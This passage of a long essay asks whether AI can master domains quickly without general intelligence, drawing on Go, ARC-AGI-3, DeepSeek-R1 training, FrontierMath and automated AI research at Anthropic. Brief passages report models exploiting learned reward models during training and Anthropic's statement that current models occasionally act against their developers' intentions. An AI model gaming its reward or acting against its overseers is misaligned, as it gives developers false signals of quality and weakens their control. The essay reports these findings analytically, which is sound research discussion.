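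Most of the successful attacks still used rings. The vision transformer can directly combine information from any points on the board, so the weakness can't be due only to the convolutional layers of the usual design. KataGo's developer kept adding attack positions to its training, and a version from May 2024 was harder to beat. But the researchers trained another attacker that made larger, oblong rings and won 56% of its games when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

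A beginner who knows that surrounded stones come off the board can apply the rule to a ring of stones as easily as to a line. KataGo's search applied the same rule without error, but its network had not learned to judge danger in a way that carried over to rings. So a player can be far better than any person on average and still lack an idea that most people get from the rules.

These results are consistent with KataGo understanding something about Go and being strong in ordinary games. The attackers had the unusual advantage of practising for as long as they liked against an opponent that never changed. Nobody can do that to a person, so nobody knows how many such weaknesses a professional has. But KataGo's weakness is in learning as well as in skill. A professional who lost to a ring would look out for rings in the next game, while KataGo would lose in the same way again until somebody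 retrained it. Even retraining on many examples left it vulnerable to new versions of the attack.

AlphaGo Zero's network also has outputs only for a 19-by-19 board, so it cannot propose a move on the extra points of a 21-by-21 board. Its input leaves out the komi, the points White gets for moving second. If the players agreed on a komi of zero, the network would still estimate who was winning as if White had the 7.5 points used in training. A person would adjust to either change after a one-sentence explanation.

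KataGo handles such changes much better because Wu trained it on boards of several sizes and varied the komi and some other rules, which he gave the network as part of its input. However, Wu had decided in advance which changes to prepare it for.

### ARC-AGI-3

To find out how well a system learns, testers need tasks that its developers did not prepare for. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds such tests and released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small games on coloured grids, without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by acting and seeing what changes. Later levels build on what earlier ones introduced.

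The games require no language or school knowledge, following Chollet's proposal that a fair comparison with people should rely only on what people seem to know from birth or soon after: that objects hold together, that some things pursue goals, and a little about number and shape. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a program that tries everything gets little credit even if it wins.

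People can solve every game in the ARC-AGI-3 test. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026, revised in April), the best AI model scored 0.50% when the test was released. The foundation's results pages show that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. They also show that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September, scored 62.7% on one set-up and 99.9% on another.

Both figures are for the same model on the same day, but the harness differed. A harness is the software that passes each screen to the model and carries out its actions. The foundation's standard harness is the same whoever developed the model, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the record it can draw on at any moment. A long game produces a long record, so what the system keeps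 can determine whether the model still has access to what a button did 100 moves ago.

The 99.9% figure is a fair measure of what the whole system can do, because people will use Astra with software around it, much as a person uses a notebook. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing how well models learn. In Chollet's terms, the extra features are prior knowledge, which counts against a system only as far as it is relevant to the task. A good way of keeping notes, unlike a list of opening moves, helps with almost any task.

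OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is a general AI. Even so, the six-month rise in scores is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2019 view, which he left open to revision, that deep learning systems generalise only locally. Practice might explain part of the rise, because developers knew the format after March and could have trained their models on similar games. That would be a milder version of buying skill. The test also has most of the properties that made Go quick to learn, such as immediate feedback and harmless mistakes. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence that it can learn in fields where each trial takes a month.

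### The case for specialists

Some researchers think AI should aim for speed of learning instead of generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the goal of general AI with that of an AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is one of the paper's four authors.

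Goldfeder and colleagues begin by arguing that people are not generally intelligent. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player ever, but any good chess program beats him, so they conclude that people are bad at chess and Carlsen is just less bad than others. Chollet had given a clearer example. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is to go to the farthest remaining point each time. The tasks look alike, but people are better at finding short routes because evolution prepared them for that task and not the other.

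Demis Hassabis objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis says that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They argue that different AI systems should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry. Because resources are limited, a system that devotes all its capacity to one task should beat a system that spreads the same capacity over many. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. They also cite negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another, and AlphaFold, which succeeded with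 a design made for proteins.

The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because most possible problems have no pattern, while the problems people care about share a lot of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several related tasks together can help. Negative transfer is a risk, but an experiment with Go suggests that developers can sometimes avoid it.

*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) compares general language models with specialised Go networks on a test of choosing moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored 34.3%, far below the 67.4% of a network that imitates beginners. The researchers then trained a general language model further on Go. It scored 88.6%, slightly above the 87.8% of a network that imitates very highly ranked players, apparently with little loss of general reasoning ability. The test covers only single moves, so it doesn't show that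 the model could win whole games against professionals.

The definition proposed by Goldfeder and colleagues is less opposed to generality than their title suggests. They reject the idea of a single system that holds every skill at once. But a system that could adapt to any task people can do would have a very wide range, which is what many people mean by general intelligence.

### One learner that works it out

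In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes treats generality as the ability to learn new fields. He contrasts three views of how AI will enter a new field, such as industrial design. Economists tend to expect people to spend years adapting AI to the work. Many AI researchers expect other AI systems to do the adapting. Byrnes expects a future AI to work out the job for itself, as people do. Eight billion people have roughly the same brain design, and becoming an industrial designer doesn't require a different one. A person operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control improves within hours.

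He doesn't think language models will ever learn like this. He expects another kind of AI, similar to the human cortex, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times. Since the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, he infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have yet to find. He thinks that once such an AI does anything impressive, making it far better than people at nearly everything will take at most 30 person-years of research. His view of architecture is close to Yudkowsky's. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the brain as "a system of systems", which is closer to Hanson's view.

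In the comments, one reader saw no important difference between an AI that does the research needed to enter a field and an AI that simply learns the skill. Byrnes answered that, to get an AI to run a restaurant, people who expect language models to become general would train a model on emails and files collected from many successful restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human owner has ever needed either. The difference matters because the records may be expensive to gather or may not exist.

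The reader agreed that the difference was real but expected it to have little effect on the speed of progress. The reader suggested that people might also build practice material for themselves if they could learn a job once and then copy the skill to everyone. A capable AI could probably run a restaurant without such material and save it for harder work.

Other objections concern the simple core. Evolution keeps changes that are useful on their own, so the brain's algorithm may consist of, say, 20 separate improvements. Researchers could find a few of them, build a weak general AI, and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that an AI with only some of the improvements would do nothing that language models can't already do, so it would impress people only when it was almost complete. That is possible, but it makes his prediction hard to check, because he expects a long period without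 visible progress. Another objection was that a simple method can still take a long time to find. Researchers took many years to find the core of a modern language model, though a 30-page guide could explain it.

Byrnes compares his future AI to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it. A commenter checked this against a training run of AlphaGo Zero, which rose from 2,400 to 4,000 Elo, roughly from a strong player to beyond the best, between hours 15 and 40. Reaching the higher level therefore took less than three times as much computation as reaching the lower one. But the commenter thought that a single run makes the range of human skill look too narrow, partly because a developer aiming only for the lower level would have used a smaller network. The commenter estimated that, with a program well suited to each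 level, playing far above the best humans would take 30 to 300 times as much computation as playing at a skilled level.

The restaurant owner is also a less pure example than it seems. By the time people open a restaurant, they have spent decades eating, handling money and dealing with others, and many have worked in someone else's kitchen. In Chollet's formula, all of this would count as prior knowledge or experience. A good learner would still have to find out whether the neighbourhood wants a fish menu, and could learn this only as fast as customers arrived. But if it ran 1,000 restaurants at once and pooled the results, it would get as much experience in a week as one owner gets in 19 years.

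## Models that start from recorded human knowledge

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text and then trains further. DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo on human games, then removed them and ended with a program that learned one game from scratch. Developers of language models, by contrast, start with a large part of what people have written, on nearly every subject, and then use reinforcement learning in domains where a program can check the answers.

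### Learning to predict text

The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training lowers

loss = −average over t of log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the actual next token, and p is the probability the model gave it based on the preceding tokens. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, its loss on that token is 2.3 bits, using logarithms to base 2. At 0.9, the loss is only 0.15 bits. To lower the loss, the model has to store a fact about Australia. It also has to learn some arithmetic to predict what follows "17 × 24 =", and some programming to predict the next line of code. The same loss applies to every subject, so nobody has to design a separate measure of success for each one.

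*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a base model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to read it all. According to DeepSeek's technical report on the base model, the training took less than two months.

At this point the model only continues text. Given a maths question, it may write an answer, or it may write another question, as if completing an exam paper. Developers therefore usually train the model next on worked solutions that people have written, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

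### Practising on answers that a program can check

In the second stage, the model practises on problems and learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek's version works as follows:

1. The model receives a problem whose correct answer is on file, or a programming task with a set of tests.
2. It writes 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
3. A program compares each answer with the correct one, or runs the code.
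4. Each attempt i gets an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r), where r_i is its score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 scores.
5. An update makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same score, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

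The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model may solve a problem correctly but write the answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Modern systems therefore check answers partly with software that recognises equivalent expressions. The reward can contain some errors, as long as a model that scores higher really is better at the task.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and his colleagues suspected that human solutions would limit what a model could discover, so they trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning. It went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning on maths, programming and logic. Its only instruction was to write out its reasoning before its answer. Its score depended equally on getting the answer right and following the required format. The team didn't use a second neural network to score the reasoning, because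 models learn to exploit such networks in long training runs.

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's solutions grew longer during training, as it began to check its work and try other approaches. It also mixed English and Chinese, which made its reasoning hard to read.

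DeepSeek fixed this in the released model, R1, by adding a few thousand readable examples and several more rounds of training. The examples at first lowered accuracy on the AIME to 59.0%, which the team attributes to the small number of examples. More reinforcement learning brought accuracy back to 74.0%, and the final R1 reached 79.8%.

The two "Zero" programs had similar amounts of practice but very different starting points.

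| | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | A network trained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Practice | 4.9 million games | About 5.3 million attempts at problems |
| Score | The winner under the rules of Go | The correct final answer, in the right format |
| How it finds something better to learn | Tree search | Comparing 16 attempts |
| Range afterwards | Go | Maths, code and science, and whatever else it learned from text |

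Guo and colleagues say that the base model's training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, much of it with worked reasoning. This let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then favour the good ones. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned indirectly from them. R1-Zero therefore shows that developers can do without a specially prepared set of worked solutions, but not that a program could learn mathematical reasoning without human examples. A network with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, which is probably also why AlphaProof started from human proofs.

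### Written knowledge and unwritten skill

The last part of Yudkowsky's three-part assumption, that AI can't quickly absorb what people have accumulated, is false for written knowledge. R1-Zero practised only on reasoning problems, but it scored 88.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to medicine. Its knowledge came almost entirely from less than two months of predicting text. That knowledge was far from complete, and the model correctly answered only 30.3% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen for their difficulty. It was also trained on far more text than any person reads, so it learned quickly only in calendar time.

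Developers have trained language models on huge amounts of text since about 2020, but the models didn't immediately overtake people in every field. So even if this barrier was never real, others have slowed progress.

One possible barrier is that much of what people know is not written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, which was then new, and found none that had succeeded using only published descriptions. The scientists needed contact with people who had already built one, and who often didn't know which details mattered. A model trained on all the papers about this laser would lack the same details.

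R1-Zero provides some evidence that practice can make up for such gaps. Published solutions usually leave out the author's false starts and checks, and DeepSeek's team thinks this makes them poor training material. R1-Zero learned through practice to check its work much more often, although its training text probably contained some examples of checking. A model can practise algebra millions of times, but to recover the missing details of the laser it would have to build lasers, or have someone build them for it. Language models therefore don't show how quickly AI can learn skills that people have neither written down nor turned into a test a computer can run.

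### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Tier 4 contains the hardest, which are research-level problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning the tier could no longer be used to distinguish between the best models.

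The two scores are for different versions of Tier 4. The first version had 50 problems, and the corrected set that Epoch released in June 2026 has 43. That update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and each fault made a right answer count as wrong, a model that scored 5% would have solved only about 9% of the sound problems.

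The rise took 14 months, in a domain that suits the second stage of training. OpenAI has published much less than DeepSeek about its training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, better training on text, or more computation spent on each problem.

### Chess and Go without an engine

General models are much weaker at board games than specialised programs. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models play 32 games each against chess programs of different strengths, and converted the results to the rating scale of Lichess, an online chess site.

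| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| Median international master | 2,560 |
| QUEEN, a language model joined to a chess network | 2,697 |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |

By the Elo formula, Gemini would score about 0.05 points per game against the median grandmaster. The best chess programs have been stronger than any person for about two decades. The ratings are rough because 32 games is a small sample, and the test did not include GPT-6 Astra.

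These models still play much better than most people. Less than a year earlier, *LLM CHESS* (2025) had found that only one model it tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average chess.com user, who was rated 611. The two sites use different scales, and *LLM CHESS* also tested whether models followed instructions, so the improvement in chess skill is hard to measure. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimate of about 1,750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model than o3, which suggests that a model's rating depends a lot on how the test presents the game.

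QUEEN has about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the big general models. Its designers connected a small language model to Leela, a chess network that plays at near-superhuman strength without search. They then improved QUEEN in rounds, much as AlphaGo Zero was trained. In each round, QUEEN explained a position and the positions after its three most promising moves, another model combined the explanations, and QUEEN learned to produce the combined version directly. The chess program Stockfish filtered out bad moves. Over seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697.

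The designers also tried replacing Leela with a written list of where every piece stood. After the first stage of training on explanations, this version chose a sound first move in only 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the version with Leela. The list contained all the information about the position, but the language model couldn't make good use of it. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged explanations on their use of chess ideas, it gave QUEEN's 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61.

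*Mixing Expert Knowledge*, which tested no model newer than early 2025, attributes general models' weakness at Go to the small amount of writing about it compared with mathematics and programming. The paper's own model, LoGos, was trained on 10 million positions from human games with moves suggested by KataGo, along with 100,000 human comments on Go, and worked solutions in maths and code. After this training, LoGos analysed Go positions in the step-by-step style of the maths solutions, but still often chose poor moves. Its choices became much more accurate after reinforcement learning with a reward based on how highly KataGo ranked the chosen move.

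Even then, such models can recommend a suitable move and explain it wrongly, according to earlier findings noted in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which tests how well they use Go terms.

QUEEN and LoGos both became strong by learning from specialised programs. A general model with access to a computer can also run a chess program, as a person would. Neither case shows whether a general model could reach the same level through its own practice alone.

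### How far the training carries over

Training on one kind of checkable problem often helps with others. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) trained models only on geometry and rewarded correct intermediate steps as well as final answers. The larger model gained 12.1 percentage points on a general mathematics competition and 3.5 on a test of general reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found that training models to construct counterexamples improved their results on other mathematics tests, and that the gain came from reinforcement learning, not from the earlier stage of imitating solutions.

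Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether the benefit extends to tasks that are hard to check. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies earned rewards for correct answers, while others earned them from a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences to score whole responses. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of open-ended responses that another language model preferred to those of an older GPT-4 model.

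| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths problems, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths practice raised the code score by 24 points, although the problems included almost no programming. It also helped with open-ended requests, but much less than conversation practice did. More checkable problems didn't close the gap, since another model that had trained on 46 times as many scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. But conversation practice helped with maths nearly as much as maths practice did.

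DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. R1-Zero scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and the final R1 scored 87.6%. The largest single gain came from the last training stage, which included rewards for people's preferences. But the team used those rewards for only 400 updates, compared with 10,400 updates for R1-Zero's training on checkable answers, because the model began to exploit the reward model when they were used for longer. When a reward is only a guess about quality, developers may have to stop training long before the model has learned all it could from practice.

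Conversation is also one of the easier things to judge, since a reader can compare two replies in a minute. These experiments don't test whether maths practice helps a model choose a drug for clinical trials or run a company.

### A cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that such models are more like print, markets and bureaucracies than like minds. A market price is an incomplete but useful summary of what thousands of buyers and sellers know. A language model likewise summarises what millions of people have written, and lets others rearrange it. Someone who asks it for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

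In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see language models as agents in the making. They write that people and animals test their beliefs against a changing world and set themselves new goals. An artificial system might do this one day, but they don't think that more data and computing power will turn language models into such a system.

On this reading, general intelligence hasn't arrived, so any fast gains have come without it, which agrees with Yudkowsky's weak conclusion. But Farrell and colleagues also credit the models' success less to their fairly simple algorithms than to libraries, the web and the people who rate answers. This is close to Hanson's emphasis on content.

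Their description fits the first stage of training better than the second. They say that language models have no conception of truth and falsity and simply sample text. R1-Zero still produced text, but its training depended on whether its answers were right, which is a limited test against something outside the text. They also expected models to be least accurate in entirely new situations. The results on FrontierMath's unpublished problems and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this claim. They could reply that a new problem may need only a new combination of recorded ideas, and they do expect models to find connections that no person has noticed.

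### A general learner

Others think that a general learner is emerging from this training. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, wrote that much of the post also applied to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). They combined a simple, standard design with a lot of computing power, and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3 was substantially better than GPT-2 mainly because it was bigger. Kokotajlo was less sure that one project was far ahead of the others, and a year later he estimated that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of everyone else.

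On this reading, the models had at least some generality before they made fast gains in mathematics and programming. Their rise on FrontierMath would then be weak evidence about what AI can do without general intelligence, because they already had a good deal of it. Practice in maths also improves their programming, which supports this reading. Their chess counts against its strongest form, since a very good general learner should play better than they do after training on so many chess books and games.

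Mathematics may not have needed such broad human knowledge, though. AlphaProof needed some to get started, but this was mainly mathematical text and code. It reached a silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Silver's return to experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, thinks that AI gained its breadth from human data and is now limited by it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides recent AI into periods. In the first, programs such as AlphaZero learned in simulators and became superhuman at narrow tasks. In the second, models that learned from human text could do a huge variety of tasks but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect a third period, in which agents learn mostly from their own experience and have both strengths. In their account, fast gains came before generality,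 and AI has yet to combine the two.

Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained to imitate people also inherits their mistakes. A model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits, and without experiments it would have had no way to learn better. Human judges impose a similar limit because they won't reward a strategy if they don't see its value. Silver and Sutton would instead reward agents for measurable results. For example, if a user asked to get fitter, the system might calculate a score from heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then change how it calculated the score if the user was unhappy with the results.

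Silver left DeepMind to pursue this idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). One of the new cofounders is Junhyuk Oh, who led the research on learning rules that machines discover. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes the company's aim of building a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The article also reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect large further gains from language models.

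The proposed rewards would often arrive slowly. For example, an agent that gives fitness advice would have to wait weeks to see a change in someone's resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton's examples of progress also began with human data. AlphaProof started from around 100,000 human proofs, and DeepSeek's model had been trained on trillions of words. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the agents that learned entirely from self-play never moved from simulation to the open-ended problems of the real world.

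## When the domain is AI research itself

Language models already work on developing better AI, an open-ended problem outside simulation. A program that masters Go changes little outside Go, and AlphaFold mainly helps biologists. But if AI systems quickly became much better at AI research, they could speed up progress in every other domain, including hacking and weapons design.

The speed of AI progress matters for catastrophic risk mainly because people need time to respond. Suppose testers take three months to find out whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. If developers finish a stronger model every month, the results will always be out of date. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes increasingly automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise". The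 experts disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were, and some saw AI research assistants as an ordinary extension of existing software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes another danger. Current models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and such faults could become more common and harder to understand if models build their successors.

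### From fast learning to better learners

The argument extends Yudkowsky's weak conclusion about Go:

1. AI can master some domains fast without general intelligence.
2. AI research may be one of these domains.
3. Progress in AI research produces better learners, which can then master other domains.

If this is right, fast gains in many domains don't require general intelligence. A system good only at AI research could come first, and general AI might be one of its products.

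Go and protein structure are good evidence that AI can master some domains without general intelligence. But Go offered unlimited practice and protein structure had a large archive of measurements, so success there doesn't show that AI research will be as easy to master.

The main objection to treating AI research as a domain like Go is that it isn't one bounded task. Researchers choose a question, design an experiment, write code, notice that a result looks odd, and decide whether to trust it. Doing all this well seems to take much of what people mean by general intelligence.

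The claim that better learners will master other domains also has a problem, because they still need something to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor make a broad version of this objection in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence because a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system. The objection is convincing for drug trials, but much less so for mathematics, software or hacking, where a system can practise on a computer. Faster AI research would therefore probably speed up progress in some domains long before others.

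### Drexler's version

Drexler argued in 2019 that automated research could accelerate AI progress without any single general agent. AI development consists of tasks that people do. As AI improves, developers can automate more of those tasks, and each one they automate helps them automate the next. The collection of tools and people improves, although no system redesigns itself.

Drexler thought this could work because the tasks are only loosely connected and none "requires universal competence". One program could search for network designs while another helped design chips and a third tested the results. By 2017 researchers had programs that discovered better network designs and better versions of gradient descent. This process could produce a general agent without requiring one. Drexler thought that putting every research ability into a single agent would make the job harder without improving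 performance.

Drexler accepted that people would still have to define new search spaces, the sets of options a program may try. A program that chooses the number and width of a network's layers can find the best combination, but it will never propose a network without layers. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, though automation could greatly speed up building and testing people's ideas.

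Drexler's argument is strong on how an acceleration could begin, but the later stages of the acceleration are harder to separate from general intelligence. By his own definition, a set of tools that could do every research task, including choosing the questions, would together have general intelligence. Until such a set existed, people would have to do the remaining tasks.

Developers in 2026 divide up the work much as Drexler described, but the AI systems they use are less specialised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. These agents run on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, which can also draft contracts and explain poems. Their success therefore doesn't show that narrow systems could do the same work.

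### Small improvements in large numbers

How much the choice of questions matters depends partly on whether progress comes from a few great ideas or many small ones. Hanson told AI Impacts that most innovation consists of many little things. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations. Hanson took this as a reason to expect steady progress in AI.

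Anthropic describes AI research in a similar way but draws a different conclusion. Major ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic considers Claude very good at this kind of work, so the company expects AI to automate much of what drives progress.

Both could be right about innovation. If progress requires thousands of small improvements, no single discovery will produce a leap, but a system that finds them all faster could still accelerate progress. Hanson's case against a local foom also relied on small insights coming from a large community. Thousands of agents might give one company something like its own community, although copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots that a varied group of people would not.

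### Code speed and research taste

Some parts of AI research have nearly all the properties that make a domain quick to learn, while others have almost none. The table gives a rough judgement of two of these parts.

| Property | Making training code faster | Choosing what to research |
|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Mostly | No |
| Cheap, exact simulator | Yes, the system can run the code itself | No, and small experiments can mislead about large models |
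| Automatic, faithful score | Mostly: running time plus checks that the output is correct | No, an idea's value may take years to become clear |
| Practice at a suitable difficulty | Plenty | Little, because few past choices come with a known best answer |
| Harmless mistakes | Yes, on an isolated machine | No, a bad choice can waste months and a lot of computing power |

Anthropic's results fit this division. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

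Anthropic reported these figures itself and warns that they don't represent a real-world training speed-up. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and engineers have usually removed the obvious waste from the code that trains large models. Comparing Claude models with each other is more informative, because they all did the same task.

Anthropic also tested the research judgement of Claude models, using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed the models only what had happened up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

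The test favours the models because the company deliberately chose moments when the researcher had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If q is the share of decisions at which researchers choose badly, a model with these win rates beats them overall with probability

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This exceeds one half only if q is above about 68%. Researchers probably don't choose badly that often, so the results show that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that Claude should replace the researcher.

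In April, Anthropic reported that agents had carried out a whole research project. People chose the problem, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and the agents designed all the experiments. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor could alone, and 100% meant it did as well as when it trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses. Choosing and judging research is difficult partly because a method can score well in a small test and still have little practical value. Anthropic thinks people are still better at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust.

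### How much faster the work has become

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* describes a later count, in which engineers submitted about five times as many changes as six months earlier, with the same caution that more code isn't necessarily better.

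In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that AI speeds up the staff's work by a factor of about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering alone. People may overestimate the benefit because they remember the tasks that AI made easy and forget the time they spent correcting it.

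METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey as evidence about risk. It thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it by itself.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Mint explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at this level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any part of the work.

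The rise is steep, but Claude did the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and grouped them into categories. One Claude model investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and another judged the level of automation. The index also measures only who does the work and doesn't show how much sooner it is finished.

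People can slow such work down even when AI does most of it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Making an agent infinitely fast without shortening the waits would make such a session only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the waits would make it 5 times as fast. So better judgement, which would let agents work with less guidance, could now save more time than faster coding.

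### The overall pace

The most important gain is in how fast AI itself improves. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's June report doesn't separate the contribution of AI research assistance from the contributions of more computing power, more data and human ideas. Marcus called the report a "bait and switch" because it showed faster programming under human direction, not a system that improved itself.

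*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses Anthropic's scores for its own models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size would have taken about six months on the previous trend.

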